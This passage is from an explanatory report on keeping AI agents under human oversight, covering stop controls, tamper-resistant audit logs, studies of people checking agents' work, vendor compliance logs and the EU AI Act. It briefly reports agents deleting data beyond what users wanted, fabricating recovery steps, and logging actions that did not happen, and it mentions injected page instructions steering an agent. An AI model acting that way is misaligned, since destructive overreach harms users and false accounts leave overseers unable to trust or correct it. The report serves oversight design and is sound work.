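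The figures also date from when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default and users had to choose automatic approval. Auto mode is now the default, so a high share of automatic sessions no longer indicates that users have come to trust the agent. New users now start without prompts, before they have learned to recognize trouble. Changes in the interruption rate would be hard to interpret too, because the automated reviewer blocks some actions that users might otherwise have interrupted.

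### People watching agents work

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat monitoring an agent and steering it as separate practices. A person can watch every step and still fail to intervene at the right one.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this using websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Participants did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

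People supervising Operator avoided preselected settings that were bad for them 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when they worked alone. For trick questions, the rates were 82 and 45 percent. Tang and colleagues' figures show that supervision improved results in ten of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four where everyone already avoided the manipulation, and worsened them in two, although the paper describes supervision as better in 14.

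Much of the improvement came from participants being cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't identified the manipulation. This is encouraging for stop controls, because users don't need to know exactly what is wrong to press one.

When watching the agent, however, participants concentrated on its chosen path and overlooked the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Participants reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66 percent of cases when supervising, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Eight said they switched between the two panels and often missed actions as the screen changed, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control.

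The results probably overstate how well people would stop a live agent. Skipping a video is easy and has no downside, and a recorded purchase can't go through while someone hesitates. The comparison was also with people working alone, so some of the improvement may have come from Operator's choices rather than the supervision.

In ordinary work, people often don't watch agents closely. About 40 percent of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed let the agent run with little active monitoring, and about a quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. One interviewee said following an agent too closely turned them into "more of a maintainer of AI". That is a reasonable objection, since a user who has to watch every step saves little time by delegating.

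The developers described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) glanced at the agent now and then or reviewed only its finished work. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Watching for long runs may catch a stuck agent, but it would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which was unusually short.

A better display can help people stop an agent sooner by shortening the time they take to notice an error, but it doesn't help with errors they never notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors in a detailed list of the agent's steps. They also found that their redesigned display helped people find errors faster.

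*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested a side panel that gave 16 people something useful to do while they waited for an agent. Their median rating for progress on the task during the wait rose from 2 to 5 out of 7. Their rating for noticing choices they hadn't asked for rose only from 5 to 6, which could easily have been chance. People who stay at the screen won't necessarily notice when to stop the agent.

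### What a stop control needs

A stop control has to work for someone who is away from the computer, alarmed and unsure what the agent is doing. It should be available on every device the user can use to instruct the agent. Yue could send messages from her phone but had to get to the Mac mini to end the process. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, a German man couldn't use his phone to silence an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2 am. Police had to enter his apartment and unplug the speaker.

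One press of the stop button should end sub-agents, background commands and scheduled tasks, unless the user chooses to keep some of them running. The phone should offer to revoke the agent's access to the connected services if it can't reach the harness.

The user also needs to know at once whether the stop worked. The interface should show "Stopping" as soon as the user presses the button, and "Stopped" only after the harness confirms that nothing is still running. OpenClaw's command for ending sub-agents gives no confirmation, according to *Slash commands*, a copy of its documentation. A chat reply such as "I've stopped" isn't enough, because the model can generate it while a background process is still running.

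After a stop, the user has to decide what to do about the work already done. Suppose they stop the agent partway through cancelling the trip. The harness could show this, with invented details:

| Action | State when the agent stopped | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel booking 4471 | Done, with a fee of €85 | Book again if a room is left |
| Move the 12 March meeting | Sent, but the calendar hasn't confirmed it | Check the calendar before trying again |
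| Email the colleague | Not sent | Send it by hand or discard it |
| Delete the trip folder | Not started | Nothing |

The calendar entry needs its own label. If the harness listed it as "not done", the user might move the meeting a second time.

Stopping an agent after a short delay is sometimes safer than stopping it immediately. If an agent is moving a folder to another disk, ending the command halfway through a file could leave a damaged copy. The harness could finish that file and then stop, provided this takes only a moment and deletes nothing further. For longer tasks, developers can mark safe stopping points in advance. The harness should still offer an immediate stop for when every further second does damage.

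Users should also be able to stop an agent without losing much work. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and "restart all over again". A user who expects this may let a run continue despite having doubts about it. If pausing keeps the completed work, the user can halt the agent when they suspect a problem and resume if they find none.

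Even a good stop control only helps if the user has enough time to use it. In the email example, a limit of ten deletions a minute would reduce the loss from 72 emails to 12. But with the same limit, deleting 5,000 emails the user does want to remove would take more than eight hours. A product could start slowly, show the user the first few deletions, and speed up once the user has approved them.

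A limit on the number of actions wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed only one. Large deletions therefore need a delay based on how much they would destroy. If Railway had held the request for an hour and alerted PocketOS, someone would have had time to cancel it. The service has to enforce this delay, since an agent with a valid token may be able to bypass the harness's checks.

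## Whether a log can show afterwards what the agent did

When nobody stops an agent in time, the user has to find out afterwards what it did. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent did, when, with what permission and to what effect. It can't prevent the first bad action, but it helps with what comes next:

- Noticing harm: in the trip example, a log can show the user that the folder is gone while they can still restore it.
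- Undoing it: a log can keep the details of the old booking for anyone who has to rebook the hotel.
- Settling who authorised what: if the user disputes the €85 fee, it matters whether they approved the cancellation themselves or an automated reviewer did.
- Improving the rules: a user who keeps restoring folders that the agent deleted needs a stricter rule for deletions.

### What an entry should contain

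A useful entry for the email in the trip example might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 14:07:12 |
| Action, with exact details | Send one email to Ana Reis at her work address, with no copies or attachments. Text: "I've had to call off the Lisbon trip. Can we meet on 19 March instead?" |
| Account used | The user's work mail, through the mail connector |
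| Permission relied on | "Always Allow" for sending mail, which the user chose on 2 March |
| Approved by | The standing rule. Nobody looked at this message before it went out. |
| Effect | The mail service accepted the message for one recipient at 14:07:13 |
| Way to undo | None. The user can send a correction. |

A log needs separate fields for the permission and the approver. On 2 March the user was thinking of a different email, so an entry that read "approved by the user" would mislead anyone investigating the mistake. An approver field would also have shown Michael and Roesner that a model, not the user, had approved the draft they were testing.

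The harness should write the log entry before it sends the call and add the effect once the service responds. Until then, the effect should read "sent, not confirmed". If the harness wrote the whole entry only after the response, a crash before then could leave a sent email with no record.

Recording exact details also makes the log a risk, because it will contain private messages and perhaps passwords. The harness can mask passwords and store a digest of each attachment instead of a copy. An investigator who has the file can then check whether it is the one the agent sent, but someone who steals the log doesn't get the file.

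### Why the agent shouldn't write its own log

In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Some of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' collection fabricated recovery steps after damaging files.

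A log from the harness is more reliable, but it wouldn't have fully solved the pizza problem. The harness can record that it clicked "Add to cart", while only the shop's records show whether the item was added. A good entry therefore combines the harness's record of the call with the service's record of the result. To get that result for the cart, the harness would have to read the page again after the click. Shell commands have a similar gap, since an entry may give only the name of a script that deleted 15,000 photographs. In that case, the list of changed files has to come from the filesystem.

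The agent's explanation still belongs in the log, labeled as the agent's own. Reading it may be the quickest way to discover that the agent misread the request.

The log also has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to. One coding agent deleted the folder that held its project's Git history, and it could as easily have deleted a log stored beside that folder.

### Different views for the user and the investigator

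Suppose the agent made 30 calls to cancel the trip, and 26 of them only read pages or searched the mailbox. The user mainly wants to know whether anything needs fixing, so their view should show the other four, starting with those they can't reverse:

1. Emailed Ana Reis. You can't recall the message.
2. Cancelled booking 4471. The hotel charged €85.
3. Moved the trip folder to the trash. You can restore it until 8 April.
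4. Moved the 12 March meeting to 19 March. You can move it back.

An investigator needs all 30 calls in order, because one of the pages the agent read may have contained hidden instructions that led it to touch the folder. The user's short list would leave that page out. Ordinary software can build both the list and the full record from the same entries, so each line of the list opens the full record behind it.

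### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors in such records. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI and could check its results against a list of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. These were probably the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues drew on.

The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many people found the record wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a step they hadn't checked immediately.

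The second study tested shorter records. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. Each person used three kinds of summary and judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each kind.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
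| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of these differences may be due to easier questions. People's explanations are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasizes the process most, had the lowest score. This is a problem for logs in general, because a list of sensible steps can reassure readers about a wrong result.

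For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full list of steps and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers measured the effect of the new display with Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

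$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, and $J$, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Result | Original display | New display | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
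| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two answers. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, 13 of 24, but also rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. People seemed to find errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so it could be chance.

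### What this means for review after the fact

A catch rate of 13 in 24 is discouraging, since the participants knew their job was to look for errors and spent almost four minutes on each answer. Many checked whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. Someone who comes back to a finished task with other work waiting would probably check less.

But participants had to decide whether an answer about the world was right, which is harder than much of what a user needs from a log. It is simpler to check whether the agent deleted a folder, and the storage service's records can show that. A short factual list of changes may well help people notice an unwanted action more often than these displays helped them notice a wrong answer, but the three studies didn't test that.

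The green check marks in the third study relied on the agent's own record. A log should show a check mark only after the harness or the service has confirmed the fact. Participants also valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. For the trip, the user would learn more from "found no expense policy, so assumed you don't need the receipts" than from ten lines about the pages the agent visited.

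### What current products record

Company administrators can now get detailed records of agents' work, though some of these records became available only recently. In March 2026, Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (the interface companies use to retrieve records) did not include Claude Cowork's activity, according to an archived help page. Anthropic advised companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

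Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced session records for both products. Each record holds the prompts, responses and tool calls, along with the user's identity and timestamps. Anthropic's current documentation also lists Claude in Chrome as covered. For some Microsoft 365 tools, the records include emails that Claude drafted. The API is for Anthropic's Enterprise and Claude Platform customers.

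Other records hold less, or last for different periods:

| Record | What it contains | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude audit log export | Events, with identifiers for chats but not their titles or content | 180 days |
| Claude activity feed | Who did what and when, without prompts or responses | Six years, but not before the company switched on the API |
| OpenAI compliance logs | Events in a company's ChatGPT workspace | 30 days, unless the company downloads them |

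Anthropic's help page on exports describes the first, and its *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese-language FAQ, describes the second. OpenAI's help pages give the 30-day limit. If a company discovers a problem more than 30 days after it happened and never downloaded its OpenAI logs, it has lost the relevant entries.

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes these logs as append-only, so new events can't overwrite old ones. For agents that a company shares across its workspace, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists events from the agent's runs, triggers, connectors and memory. Ninety-nine percent of events reach the log within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an inquiry but far too slow to stop an agent. The same event can also arrive twice, so an investigator has to compare event numbers to avoid counting one payment as two.

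An append-only log shows that nobody altered an entry later, but the entry could have been wrong from the start. The records may also lack some of the fields in the email example. Anthropic's list of fields for its session records includes the call, the user and the time, but not the permission that allowed the call, who approved it or how to undo it. An investigator could see that Claude had sent the email, but not whether a person had agreed to it.

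Individual users mostly have their chat history as a record of what an agent did. According to the security vendor Magic Mirror Security's summary of OpenAI's documentation, screenshots and action logs from OpenAI's now-retired agent mode stayed available until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. Someone who deleted old chats would also have deleted the record of what the agent had done in their accounts.

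### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The four most relevant articles divide the duties between providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help people identify risks and monitor its use |
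| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article states what the log is for but doesn't require it to name an approver or an account.

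The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs, but if other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different retention period, that period applies.

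None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Arthur Cox, a law firm, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
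- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that these duties apply to an agent only if it counts as a high-risk system, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that cancels a private trip probably wouldn't. The user of the second agent would have no duty to keep logs anyway, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Most of the incidents with mailboxes, photographs and shopping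 described so far therefore seem to fall outside these four articles.

The oversight studies also raise doubts about Article 14. Staff might still miss almost half the errors even if a provider warned them about automation bias and gave them a display that explains the system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The inaccurate green check marks are an example of a design problem that telling people to be careful wouldn't have fixed.

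### Regulating agents through their interfaces

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators require particular features in the interface. It compares this with laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails or make software usable by people with disabilities. A rule about the interface can also force changes to the underlying software, because a developer can't offer a real stop button without building a way to stop the agent.

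One paper examines 22 publicly available agent systems and identifies six design patterns that a regulator could require. It also describes what could go wrong with each pattern.

| Pattern | What the user gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step account, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match what drove the agent, and long accounts overwhelm people |
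| Control transfer | Ways to interrupt the agent or take over | Actions already in progress may be hard to halt cleanly |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision while the agent is on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | People may look at the screen without paying attention |
| Custom rules | Limits and approval conditions that override the defaults | Rules may be ambiguous, and an agent may nudge the user to approve |
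| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Developers may bury it in a settings menu |
| Sandbox display | Confirmation that the agent is in a sandbox, and whether the sandbox is intact | A poor measure may reassure people about a broken sandbox |

Some of these features make products easier to use, so developers already have a reason to offer them. Feng and colleagues still want rules, because a company could remove a feature for convenience or after a test showed that people clicked less. They recommend starting with the features companies have the least incentive to build, learning from the regulation of manipulative designs, and preparing outside evaluators to check that each feature works.

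The case against writing designs into law is that nobody yet knows which ones work. The first pattern is close to the display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, where people missed errors even though they could see every step. They conclude that describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". A law that required such a display could strengthen the illusion, because companies could point to the display as proof of oversight. Similarly, a rule that made coding agents ask before every command would have locked in the kind of prompt that Anthropic tested, and most of its testers missed a dangerous command when using it.

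Another difficulty is that agents can change faster than laws take effect. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the first date for its high-risk duties is more than three years later. Claude Code's default way of approving actions changed for most users within a few months in 2026.

Feng and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want user tests to catch rules that backfire, and they don't present their six patterns as a complete list. But they advise starting where companies have the least incentive, which leads them to the sandbox display. A regulator who followed that advice would begin with the feature that is hardest to specify, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled on good measures for it.

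Rules that specify results would stay useful longer than rules that specify screen design. A law could require a complete log that the agent can't alter, a stop that ends every background process, and a "disconnect" button that ends access, while leaving the layout to the company. It would need more detail than Article 12 provides, or a log that omits who approved each action could still comply. An evaluator could have an agent carry out 20 known actions, then check that the log contains all 20 with the right amounts, accounts and approvers. The same test would work after the company redesigned its interface.
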